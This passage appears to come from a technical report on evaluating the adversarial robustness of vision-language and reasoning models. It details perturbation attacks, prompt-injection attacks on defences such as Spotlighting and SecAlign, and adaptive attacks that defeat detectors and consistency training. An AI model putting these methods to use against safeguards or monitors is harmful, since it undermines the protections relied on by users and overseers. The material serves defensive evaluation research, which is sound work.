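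The components matter because none of the models saw a security specification and an attack together during training. Delta2-LLaVA learned to interpret perturbed images and to follow instructions. The hypothesis relies on compositional generalisation, the ability to combine skills learned separately. It predicts that the lead of robust models over weaker ones will grow as computation increases.

The hypothesis is hard to test precisely, because the experiments don't separately measure how close attacked images are to the training data. McDonald and colleagues use the amount of adversarial training and the size of ε as stand-ins. The three models also differ in more than adversarial training, since Delta2-LLaVA's encoder was trained from scratch on web-scale data. Three models are too few to separate these factors.

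### Repeating the instruction in the prompt

Another experiment increased computation by lengthening the prompt. The model had to name an object's colour, shape or texture in one word. In one example, the object was a red football and the attacker's target was "Gold". The security specification told the model to follow the accompanying text if it conflicted with the image, and the text said that a red ball sat in the grass. The researchers repeated that sentence K times. At K = 0, the prompt had no specification.

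They counted the PGD steps needed to make the model give the target answer, up to 100. The main results average over 12 settings, covering three attributes for each of four images: a red ball, a speed limit sign, an iPod and a sea urchin. In one variant, the question used the word "object" instead of the item's name. Another replaced the repeated sentence with random tokens, but covered only the shape of the red ball. The table gives the results at ε = 64/255.

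| Text in the prompt | Model | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object named, description repeated | LLaVA | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Object named, description repeated | FARE-LLaVA | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Object named, description repeated | Delta2-LLaVA | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |
| Object not named, description repeated | LLaVA | 5.2 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Object not named, description repeated | FARE-LLaVA | 8.3 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
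| Object not named, description repeated | Delta2-LLaVA | 13.8 | 39.7 | 56.4 | 61.1 |
| Random tokens, ball only | LLaVA | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Random tokens, ball only | FARE-LLaVA | 12.0 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Random tokens, ball only | Delta2-LLaVA | 15.5 | 27.5 | 18.0 | 27.5 |

The main result agrees with the hypothesis. Between K = 0 and K = 5, the average number of steps the attack needed rose from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2-LLaVA and from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA. But about two-thirds of the increase for Delta2-LLaVA came with the first copy of the sentence, which added both the instruction and the correct answer to the prompt. The next four copies added only 12.4 steps, and the averages have standard errors of 8 to 10 steps. The experiment is much better evidence that a robust model can use a correct text hint than that it benefits from more computation.

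Random tokens also helped Delta2-LLaVA, but the effect was smaller and less consistent. Delta2-LLaVA took 37.5 steps at K = 2 but only 18 at K = 3. These results come from two runs on a single image, while the other rows average all 12 settings, so the comparison can't show precisely how much the content matters. The prompt with random tokens also kept the instruction to follow the text, which may explain some of the increase from 15.5 to 27.5 steps at K = 1, even though the text was meaningless.

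A better control would keep the instruction and add fluent sentences about something else. Another control would state the correct answer once and fill the remaining space with unrelated text. If performance still improved with length, that would be evidence that the extra computation itself helps.

The comparison between LLaVA and FARE-LLaVA supports the hypothesis less. When the question didn't name the object, K = 5 increased the number of steps by 3.3 for LLaVA but only 0.9 for FARE-LLaVA, although FARE-LLaVA is the more robust model. This reversal may be due to chance, since FARE-LLaVA gained 5.1 steps at K = 4.

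McDonald and colleagues expected FARE-LLaVA to gain more from the specification at a smaller perturbation budget, because the attacked images would be closer to those it had trained on. Repeating the sentence five times raised the number of steps the attack needed from 18.8 to 27.2 at ε = 16/255, and from 6.7 to 9.2 at ε = 64/255. The gain in steps was more than three times as large at the smaller budget (8.4 compared with 2.5), but the proportional gains were closer, at 45% and 37%, and the standard errors at the smaller budget are about 7 steps. Whether the specification was more useful at the smaller budget depends largely on whether an extra step matters as much when the attack needs 19 steps as when it needs 7.

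At ε = 64/255, when McDonald and colleagues attacked Delta2-LLaVA with the target "Cube", the ball in the image began to look like a cuboid, and PGD produced a more convincing cuboid when they added the specification. On LLaVA, the perturbation looked like noise and the ball stayed round. This suggests that Delta2-LLaVA was still basing its answer on what the image showed. Some successful attacks at this budget may therefore not be errors in the ordinary sense, because a person might also call the altered object a cube.

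### A grid of prefill tests

An evaluator can use prefills to find out how an attack works, as long as they keep the results separate from the main success rate. The grid below covers four kinds of prefill, each scored in two ways. In the forced column, the evaluator closes the reasoning after the supplied text and measures the target's probability. In the free-running column, the evaluator lets the model continue the reasoning before it answers.

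| Prefill | Forced evaluation | Free-running evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| None | How far the perturbation changes the answer when the model does no reasoning | The success rate when the model writes its whole response |
| Trace from the clean image | How far the perturbation changes the answer directly, after reasoning it has not affected | Whether a correct start protects the model as it continues |
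| Random tokens, same length as the clean trace | How much the length and position of the text matter, apart from its content | Whether the model ignores the nonsense and reasons as usual |
| Trace from the attacked image | The combined effect through the trace and directly on the answer | How much of the damage the supplied part of the trace has already done |

Each test also needs a run on the clean image with the same prefilled text, to measure how likely the target is without the perturbation. When that text is the trace from the attacked image, this run also measures the harm from the trace alone, as in the trace swaps by Chen and colleagues.

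The free-running column requires an unfinished trace, because a model given a complete one only writes the answer, and the result is a noisier version of the forced score. Cutting the clean and attacked traces after a quarter, half and three-quarters of their length shows when the attack takes effect. If the model answers "cube" just as often when it receives only the first quarter of an attacked trace as when it receives more of the trace, the later reasoning probably adds little harm and corrects few mistakes.

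In the football example, the attack on frozen trace A would have a forced score of 0.62 after traces from the clean image and 0.29 after traces from the attacked one. Comparing the two scores shows the shift towards trace C, which the score after clean traces alone would not show.

The forced score, averaged over attacked traces, should match the free-running success rate, apart from sampling noise, because both estimate P(δ). A clear mismatch therefore points to a mistake in the procedure, such as joining the tokens in the wrong place, using a different end marker, or counting "a cube" in one test but not the other.

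This check works only if the evaluator uses every sampled trace. Keeping only traces from successful runs overstates the attack's success rate, because this selection favours traces that make the target more likely. In the football example, the target's average probability is 0.60 over the traces from runs that ended in "cube", about twice the true success rate of 0.29.

The forced score can also be more precise than counting answers from free runs, because it measures how likely the model was to answer "cube" rather than only whether it did. With 20 traces in the football example, the standard error is about 10 percentage points for counted answers and 7 for averaged probabilities. The forced score takes little extra compute once the traces exist.

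The evaluator must also choose between reusing one perturbed image and optimising a new one for each prefill. Reusing an image shows how the text changes the effect of one attack. McDonald and colleagues instead measured how hard each setting is to attack, which requires a new attack for each prefill. If a reused image fails after a clean trace, the trace may have protected the model, or the attack may not transfer to that setting. Running both tests can distinguish these explanations.

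McDonald and colleagues tested no prefill, a clean description and random tokens, but they did not test a prefill generated from the attacked image. This favours the defender, because a model under attack may describe the image wrongly, and prefilling a correct description prevents that error. LLaVA, for example, mistook an attacked picture of a bird for a person swimming. But models can give less weight to inserted text than to their own reasoning, so prefilling a clean description may also understate how much correct reasoning would help if the model wrote it itself.

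Some providers' interfaces accept prefilled responses and others ignore them, as Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, note.

### Forced reasoning lengths

Budget forcing also puts the evaluator's text into the response, either a marker that cuts the reasoning off or "Wait" to extend it. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, adding "Wait" raised the s1 model's accuracy from 50% to 57%, which is two more correct answers.

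An attack can become less successful as the reasoning budget grows because the model reasons better, is no longer cut off by a low limit, or changes its answer in response to the inserted words. This matters for the dispute over reasoning and robustness because Wu and colleagues used budget forcing when they found that open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 became more robust with more computation, as long as the reasoning stayed hidden.

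*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Guojun Wu, 2025) separated the effects of maximum and minimum token budgets on AIME24. Most of the improvement with longer budgets arose because shorter budgets lowered accuracy. Models that usually write short solutions began to lose correct answers when the limit was about 100 tokens below what they needed. The s1 model could sometimes still answer correctly with a third of its original output, probably because it often reaches the answer early and then checks it.

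A low limit on reasoning length, such as 100 tokens, can have much the same effect as the stop-reasoning attack, even without any perturbation. If the model is cut off while comparing the ball's outline and panels and answers "cube", the limit may have contributed to the error as much as the attack did. Running the model on clean images with the same limit shows how often it makes this mistake without the attack.

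The limit doesn't always work, either. Guojun Wu found that adding a hint or an instruction at the end of the response did not stop four other models from reasoning. A new system prompt worked for three of them, but the fourth, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, kept reasoning. The evaluator should therefore check that the model answers after the forced marker, and record how many responses reached the limit, because the limit has no effect on the others.

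Adding "Wait" has different problems. In one of Guojun Wu's examples, a model first concluded that 9.11 was larger than 9.8, corrected itself after one "Wait", and went back to the wrong answer after another. But across four models, between 70% and 99% of answers stayed the same after the first "Wait". After the second, DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response 87% of the time. A response with twice as many tokens may therefore contain hardly any new reasoning.

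In an attack, these reversals can look like an effect of the perturbation. Suppose the model answers "ball" at first and "cube" after the second "Wait". The perturbation may have kept pushing the model towards "cube", or the repeated interruptions may have made it change a correct answer. Running clean and attacked images with the same number of interruptions gives a fair comparison. The evaluator should also score only the last answer, because counting a success whenever "cube" appears would give the attacker more chances as the budget grows.

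*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes two ways to force a longer trace. One adds "Wait" a set number of times and lets the total length vary. The other keeps adding "Wait" until the trace reaches an exact number of tokens. Exact lengths make budgets easier to compare, but a model that would have stopped after 500 tokens may need many more interruptions to reach 4,000 than one that would have stopped after 3,000. Reporting both the trace length and the number of interruptions makes this difference visible.

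The attack has to use the same forcing rule as the evaluation. If the evaluator adds "Wait" only when scoring, the attack becomes a transfer attack, because PGD optimised the image for traces that ended naturally. The gradient pass should include every inserted word where the evaluator will put it. The inserted words need no gradient of their own, since the perturbation can't change them, but they affect all the text that follows.

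### The prefilled final answer

Even when the model writes its whole trace, an evaluator can change the result by supplying the opening of the answer. McDonald and colleagues supplied the opening and limited the rest of the answer to five tokens. A fixed opening makes scoring easier because the model has to commit to an answer and the target always begins in the same place. But it also excludes responses in which the model would have expressed doubt, kept reasoning or given no answer.

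Suppose that after a given trace, the model would begin a final answer in only 80% of free runs, and that it answers "cube", the target, half the time after that opening. The attack's success rate is then 50% with the opening prefilled but 40% in free runs, assuming that runs without the opening never produce the target. If the attack instead counts any error, including a missing answer, prefilling can lower the measured rate. In this example, the error rate is 50% with the opening prefilled and 60% in free runs, where 40% of runs give a wrong answer and 20% give none.

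The answer format can also affect the result. Five tokens are enough for "cube" but not for a sentence that considers "cube" and then rejects it, so with a short limit the evaluator may record a wrong first word that the model would have corrected. To measure the effect, the evaluator can generate the answer twice from the same completed traces, with and without the prefilled opening. This adds only a few tokens per run. Because the image and the reasoning are the same, any difference between the two scores comes from the opening and the token limit.

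## Why results on fixed adversarial examples can mislead

Optimising a new attack for every model, prompt and reasoning budget takes a lot of compute, and a gradient attack is impossible without the weights. Many evaluations therefore reuse a fixed set of adversarial examples. A model that is fooled by one of them is vulnerable to it, but if none of them works, the model may be robust or the examples may not transfer to that model in that setting.

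### Why an old example can stop working

A perturbation exploits details of the models that the attacker optimised it on. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* shows how much this matters. Its attack, M-Attack-V2, perturbs an image until open image encoders give it features similar to those of a chosen target picture, and succeeds if a closed model then describes the image as though it showed the target. In one test, the researchers changed only the pair of encoders used to make the images. The encoders differ in patch size, the width of the squares into which they cut an image. The table gives success rates in per cent.

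| Encoders used to make the images | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2 encoders, 14-pixel patches | 91 | 5 | 81 |
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94 | 6 | 92 |
| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 96 | 16 | 91 |
| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79 | 70 | 59 |

Claude looks more robust than GPT-4o by 88 points on images from the 14-pixel CLIP encoders, but by only 9 points on images from the 32-pixel encoders, where it also looks less robust than Gemini. An evaluator who had only the 14-pixel images would conclude that Claude was far more robust than GPT-4o, and might credit its extended thinking.

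The prompt can matter in the same way. An attacker may optimise an image for a prompt that asks the model to describe it, while the evaluator asks the model to choose from a list of labels. With a reasoning model, the context also includes a reasoning trace that the attacker's stand-in models did not generate.

An evaluation that reuses one set of adversarial images at every reasoning budget can't show whether longer reasoning makes the model more robust or only makes those images less effective. As an invented example, suppose images optimised against a model with a budget of 100 reasoning tokens succeed 80% of the time at that budget, but 30% of the time when the model gets 16,000 tokens. If new images optimised at 16,000 tokens also succeed 80% of the time, longer reasoning has weakened only the old images.

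### Attack-Bard and o1

Attack-Bard is the best-known fixed set of adversarial images in the dispute over reasoning and robustness. It contains clean and perturbed versions of 200 photographs of objects, animals and scenes. Its creators perturbed the images at ε = 16/255 on an ensemble of surrogate models, which stand in for the real target. Zaremba and colleagues report that the perturbed images fooled GPT-4V 45% of the time.

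They ran both versions on o1-v, a model from the o1 series that accepts images, and published the results as a plot. McDonald and colleagues read the attack success rate off the plot as 46%, falling to 39% at the largest amount of reasoning shown. On 200 images, that difference is 14 fewer errors.

Zaremba and colleagues conclude that more reasoning consistently improves robustness on these images, but they also found that it improved accuracy on clean images. Any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker, so a model that gets better at naming objects will seem more robust. McDonald and colleagues put more weight on the plateau at 39%, well above the near-zero rates in many of the text experiments. They also note that the o1-v tests used defensive prompts that Zaremba and colleagues did not publish, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

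Under either reading, we still don't know how o1-v would do against images optimised for it. Zaremba and colleagues note that the images they tested came from an adaptive process, but that this process didn't target their models.

### Chain of thought on clean and attacked images

McDonald and colleagues ran the same images on five models that don't reason by default. In one condition, the model gave only the number of a label, in at most five tokens. In the other, it got a chain-of-thought prompt to describe the image in detail first, and had up to 500 tokens in total. The three LLaVA models chose among 30 labels and the two larger models among 1,000. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last two columns give the gap between clean and attacked images.

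| Model | Clean, no reasoning | Clean, reasoning | Attacked, no reasoning | Attacked, reasoning | Gap, no reasoning | Gap, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 | 31.5 | 37.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5 | 68.5 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 36.5 | 41.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 | 67.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 44.0 | 49.5 |

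Chain of thought raised FARE-LLaVA's accuracy by 9.5 points on both clean and attacked images. McDonald and colleagues see this as evidence that adversarial training preserves the benefit of reasoning under attack. In the three models without adversarial training, the gain was 4.5 to 6 points smaller on attacked images than on clean ones. McDonald and colleagues report statistically significant gains on attacked images only for FARE-LLaVA and Delta2-LLaVA, but the difference between FARE-LLaVA's gain and LLaVA's 6.5-point gain is only six images.

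But the gap for FARE-LLaVA stayed at 5.5 points. Reasoning improved the model's object naming by 9.5 points on both perturbed and unperturbed images. That gain can reasonably count as a benefit of switching reasoning on, but these figures show no sign that reasoning counteracts the perturbation.

The wider gap for LLaVA doesn't show that reasoning made it more vulnerable, either. The perturbations removed 45% of its clean accuracy without reasoning (31.5 of 69.5 points) and 46% with it (37.5 of 82.0). The gap grew in percentage points because LLaVA's clean accuracy was higher with reasoning.

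The same calculation comes close to predicting the whole table. Suppose the attack removes the same share of a model's clean accuracy with reasoning as without it. The accuracy on attacked images with reasoning would then be 44.8% for LLaVA, 64.7% for FARE-LLaVA, 72.5% for Delta2-LLaVA, 29.1% for Llama and 15.4% for Qwen. These predictions are off by at most 2.6 points, or about five images. Robust models would gain more from reasoning because they can still interpret more of the attacked images. This explanation is compatible with the RICH hypothesis that reasoning helps more when a model can interpret the attacked data, but it doesn't require reasoning to undo any of the attack's damage.

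In another experiment, McDonald and colleagues had the LLaVA models describe each image and gave the descriptions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose a label with either little reasoning or a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens. One attacked image showed an American coot. LLaVA described a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" at both settings. Delta2-LLaVA described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude chose "redshank" with little reasoning and "American coot" with more. Extra reasoning didn't help across the attacked images when the descriptions came from LLaVA.

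Claude had only the text, so this result shows that reasoning can't recover information missing from a description. It doesn't show what happens inside a single vision-language model, which can draw on the image again while it reasons.

### A reasoning model with a more robust encoder

McDonald and colleagues also tested a model trained to reason at length, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, with budget forcing on the attacked Attack-Bard images. The ordinary version gained little from thousands of reasoning tokens. A version whose image encoder they had adversarially fine-tuned gained significantly more. In one example, the picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The robust version's 2,048-token trace contained 28 mentions of the snout. The ordinary version's trace contained four, then a statement that the snout was absent, and its answer was wrong.

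This comparison is more relevant to reasoning models than the chain-of-thought tests are, but it still relies on perturbations made for other encoders. Fine-tuning an encoder changes its features, so an old perturbation may stop working even if a new one would work just as well. McDonald and colleagues report no white-box attack on either version of InternVL.

Their own results on FARE-LLaVA show why such a test could change the conclusion. At ε = 16/255, Attack-Bard lowered that model's accuracy by only 5.5 points. White-box PGD at the same ε made it give the attacker's chosen answer after an average of about 19 steps. The two tests used different images and questions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the model clearly looked more robust on the fixed images.

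The fine-tuning may also have been too weak to protect InternVL from a strong attack. Each update used two PGD steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel at most 4/255 from where the attack starts, although the version in the main result had a nominal training budget of ε = 12/255.

The training results don't entirely fit the idea that more robust models gain more from reasoning. Encoders trained with ε = 4/255 did better on attacked images with one reasoning token, but gained less from longer reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that the training had already produced most of the possible gain. They also found lower clean accuracy at small training budgets.

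They ran each evaluation 30 times because the set is small. This reduces the noise from sampling different traces but adds no new images, so it can't show whether the result holds beyond these 200. The main result also uses a checkpoint from halfway through one of several training runs, and they compared all the runs on the same images. If the scores influenced the choice of checkpoint, the result may be somewhat too favourable. In the comparison of training runs, the clean scores come only from tests with one reasoning token, so we can't check whether the gap between scores on clean and attacked images shrank as reasoning grew.

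### Newer transfer attacks on closed models

A closed model's score can change a lot when attackers improve their methods. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* compares several transfer attacks on the same models, all at ε = 16/255, including SSA-CWA, which comes from the paper that introduced Attack-Bard. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
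|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA | 11 | 12 | 17 |
| M-Attack | 40 | 40 | 85 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60 | 61 | 97 |
| M-Attack-V2 with two more surrogates | 73 | 75 | 99 |

An evaluator who used only SSA-CWA would have reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 89% of attacks, but it resisted only 27% with the strongest attack in the table. A white-box attack could succeed even more often, since none of these attackers had access to the model's gradients.

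The results at smaller budgets need the same caution. At ε = 4/255, no tested transfer attack succeeded more than 20% of the time on the GPT-6 models. This could mean that the models are robust to small perturbations, or that small perturbations transfer poorly. In Chen and colleagues' visual-search test, white-box PGD with the same budget removed most of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers.

M-Attack-V2 also succeeded on 98% of its images against OpenAI's o3, which can reason about images. An attack counted as successful if a language model rated the response's similarity to the target description above 0.3, a fairly lenient threshold. On a keyword measure, 91% of responses matched at least a quarter of the target's keywords, 71% matched half and 23% matched all. In some cases o3 detected suspicious visual artefacts, but its final answer still followed the target.

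The paper concludes that visual reasoning adds little robustness, but its experiment can't show how much difference reasoning made because it didn't include a version of o3 that reasons less. It does show that reasoning didn't stop this attack. The nearest comparison is GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning stage. The attack succeeded on that model 99% of the time.

Most of these experiments used 100 image pairs, and success rates from sets of this size can also vary considerably. M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-6 Luna was 58%, 72% and 76% in different experiments in the paper, with what appear to be the same settings. A 7-point change, like the one for o1-v, would be hard to interpret given that much variation.

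### Reused attacks at different reasoning levels

Zaremba and colleagues measured reused and new attacks on the same model in a human red-teaming study. Forty people wrote text prompts to make o1-preview break its content policies at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they were attacking. They collected 20 successful prompts per level. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels, testing each level with 80 reused prompts.

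| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts to find a successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of reused attacks | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Between levels 2 and 4, the success rate of reused attacks fell from 30% to 20%, but finding a new attack still took about 16 attempts. An evaluator who tested only the reused attacks would miss this and conclude that the extra reasoning had removed a third of the vulnerability.

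The sample is too small for these results to be conclusive. A fall from 30% to 20% is a difference of 8 prompts out of 80, and each average number of attempts comes from 20 successful attacks. If every attempt had the same chance of working, an average of 16 would have a standard error of about 3.5.

Level 5 needed more attempts (22.6), even though reused attacks succeeded about as often there as at levels 3 and 4. If that increase is real, robustness improved at level 5 but the results on reused prompts didn't show it.

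The design may also exaggerate how much the success rate of reused attacks fell. Level 1 was tested on prompts that had worked at levels 2 to 5, while level 5 was tested on prompts that had worked at levels 1 to 4. If the higher levels are harder to attack, the prompts that worked there are probably stronger, and level 1 was tested on all of them. Testing every level on the same prompts would avoid this problem.

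Some of the failures may be unrelated to the reasoning level. The model samples its responses, so a prompt that worked once might fail on a second try at the same level. Zaremba and colleagues don't report how often the prompts worked again at their original level, which would have been a useful baseline.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defence

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that compare fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models, including some against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the model has to process. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

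Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, resemble a security specification. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a public benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. An adaptive attack, in which a language model proposed changes and a genetic algorithm kept the best candidates, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive attack.

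REINFORCE raised GCG's success rate against the circuit breakers defence from 2% to 23%. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, and it succeeded against the same defence 100% of the time. The two studies' set-ups differ, but an evaluator who stopped at 23% would still have seriously underestimated the defence's vulnerability.

How much the attacker knows about the defence also matters. MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions, failed 76% of the time against an attack that used no knowledge of how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew the method.

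Nasr and colleagues argue that small, fixed sets of attacks encourage overfitting, because developers often design or train a defence against the same known attacks. Their study shows that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence is robust. It doesn't show that reasoning fails in the same way, because none of the 12 defences consisted of longer reasoning.

### Consistency training on reasoning models

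Shah, Brinkmann and Angell make the same comparison on reasoning models in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (May 2026). They compared two methods of training five models to respond to a prompt containing an injected instruction as if the instruction weren't there. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to reproduce the trace and answer it gave to the clean prompt, which lacks the injected instruction. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model so that its internal vectors at the last few tokens before the response match those from the clean prompt.

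The injected instruction was to print "Hacked!". The fixed attacks used four standard templates. For the adaptive attack, the researchers trained a small language model by reinforcement learning against each defended model. The adaptive attack counted as successful if any of eight attempts worked. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | ACT, fixed attacks | ACT, adaptive attack | BCT, fixed attacks | BCT, adaptive attack |
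|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2 | 63.0 | 1.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 59.3 | 2.5 | 94.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2 | 49.5 | 17.8 | 42.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3 | 37.0 | 27.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 2.0 | 96.3 | 3.1 | 98.1 |

With BCT, Qwen3-8B seemed almost immune to the fixed attacks, which succeeded 2.5% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded on 94.4% of the test examples. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since the fixed figure is an average over single attempts. But with eight independent attempts, each with a 2.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is only 18%, so the scoring can't explain most of the difference.

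The training data probably helped the models against the fixed attacks in particular, because it included simple injections and forged responses, and two of the four test templates use the same ideas. An attacker who can try other wordings doesn't have to rely on those ideas.

On GPT-OSS-20B, the fixed attacks also gave the wrong ranking of BCT and ACT as defences against an adaptive attacker. The fixed attacks succeeded less often against BCT (27.6%) than against ACT (39.3%), but the adaptive attack succeeded more often against BCT (57.4%) than against ACT (37.0%).

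Results from adaptive attacks can also mislead. For ACT on GPT-OSS-20B, the fixed attacks succeeded in 39.3% of single attempts, while the adaptive attack broke only 37.0% of examples with eight attempts each. A real attacker could have used the fixed templates, so 37.0% must understate the model's vulnerability. An adaptive attack should include the known attacks among its candidates, so that it can't do worse than they do.

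Shah and colleagues didn't run a white-box gradient attack, and they acknowledge that one might defeat either defence.

### When fixed examples make a model look too weak

Fixed examples can also make a model look more vulnerable than it is, if the evaluator counts mistakes that the perturbation didn't cause. Without chain of thought, Delta2-LLaVA labelled 38% of the attacked Attack-Bard images wrongly. Reported as an attack success rate, this is about the same as o1-v's 39%. But Delta2-LLaVA also labelled 38% of the clean images wrongly, so the perturbations didn't raise its overall error rate.

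Strict labels make the results more misleading. After FARE-LLaVA described the attacked photograph of a coot as a black duck, Claude chose "drake". This counts as an error just as "seashore" does, although "drake" is much closer to the truth and a model could easily make the same mistake with a clean photograph.

Choosing examples for their difficulty can also inflate the error rate. ImageNet-A, another set that Zaremba and colleagues used with o1-v, contains unmodified photographs selected because they are hard for image classifiers. A high error rate on such a set is a poor estimate of how often the model fails on ordinary photographs, and it does not show that an attacker could make the model fail on a particular photograph.

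Forced scoring can also overstate weakness, because the evaluator may supply a trace that the defended model would be unlikely to write. Shah and colleagues tested this with requests the models are trained to refuse. They took traces in which the undefended model had decided to comply, placed them in the defended model's reasoning, and let it write the answer. For most of the five models, the BCT version complied, while the ACT version refused at least 98% of the time for all five.

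When the models wrote their own traces, BCT often resisted attacks much better. The adaptive attack on such requests succeeded only 1% of the time against the BCT version of GPT-OSS-20B and about 15% of the time against the BCT version of Phi-4-reasoning. The result with forced traces is relevant if an attacker can prefill the reasoning, and it suggests that BCT's protection depends on the trace. But it shouldn't be taken as the success rate of an attacker who controls only the input.

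### What fixed sets are good for

Fixed examples work well as regression tests, which check whether a change to a system has brought back an old failure. Suppose a team changes how its system resizes images, reruns Attack-Bard, and finds 12 new errors. The team can inspect those 12 images and decide whether to undo the change. If it instead finds 12 fewer errors, the system may be more robust, or the new resizing may have disrupted perturbations that an attacker could easily rebuild.

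Fixed adversarial examples are also a practical choice for closed models, where the evaluator can't compute gradients. Making new images with several recent methods and several kinds of surrogate encoder is then better than relying on one old set. The evaluator can count an original image as vulnerable if any of its perturbed versions fools the model, as long as each version gets the same number of attempts and the clean image gets as many attempts as all the versions combined. Otherwise, a model that makes occasional random errors will look more vulnerable as the number of versions grows.

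Whichever set they use, evaluators should run the clean version of every image with the same prompt and reasoning budget as the attacked version. They should report how many images the model got right when clean and wrong when attacked, and how many it got wrong when clean and right when attacked.

With an open-weight model, fixed examples can save some compute. An image that already fools the model shows that the model is vulnerable without a new attack, provided that the model gets the clean version right and the error recurs in fresh runs. For the other images, PGD can use the old perturbation as one starting point, alongside random ones. Only attacks that still fail after that optimisation provide much evidence of robustness to a white-box attacker.

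## Check whether the attack or the model explains a failure

A low success rate can mean that the model resists the attack or that the attacker set it up badly. The evaluator needs other tests to tell these apart.

### How earlier defences came to look robust

Many early defences for image classifiers seemed to work because they spoiled the attacker's gradients. Some added a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding the pixels. Others added randomness, so that a gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called these obfuscated gradients and found them in seven of nine recent defences. They adapted the attack to each of the seven, breaking six completely and one partly. Against rounding, for example, the attacker can round the pixels when computing the answer but ignore the rounding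 when computing the gradient.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this experience into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but the problem continued. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 newer defences whose creators had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

A detector that catches a simple attack can fail against one adapted to it. In 2026, Trinh and colleagues built a detector that checks whether the actions of DeepThinkVLA, the robot model that writes a plan, fit that plan. They scored it by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen attacked case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The score was 0.996 against a simple attack and 0.493 against one adapted to the detector, which is no better than chance.

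Sampled reasoning also blocks gradients and makes them random, though nobody designed it as a defence. The classic checks therefore apply to reasoning models, with some changes.

### Raise the perturbation budget

With no limit on ε, the attacker can replace the whole image. An attack with the target "cube" could turn the football into a photograph of a cube, so its success rate should approach 100% as ε grows. If the rate levels off at 60%, the gradient may not be reaching the pixels, or the steps may be too small to use the larger budget.

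The attacks by McDonald and colleagues behave as they should when the prompt contains no security specification. The table gives the average number of PGD steps needed when the question did not name the object.

| Model | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 63.0 | 17.8 | 8.3 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | No success in 100 steps | 98.6 | 13.8 |

A security specification complicates this check. A model that perfectly followed the instruction to trust the text over the image would answer "round" even when shown a real cube, so the attack would fail at any ε. The evaluator should therefore raise ε without the specification first. If the success rate reaches 100% without the specification but not with it, the evaluator can check whether the model is following the instruction by showing it a real photograph of a cube with the full prompt.

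### Add steps and restarts

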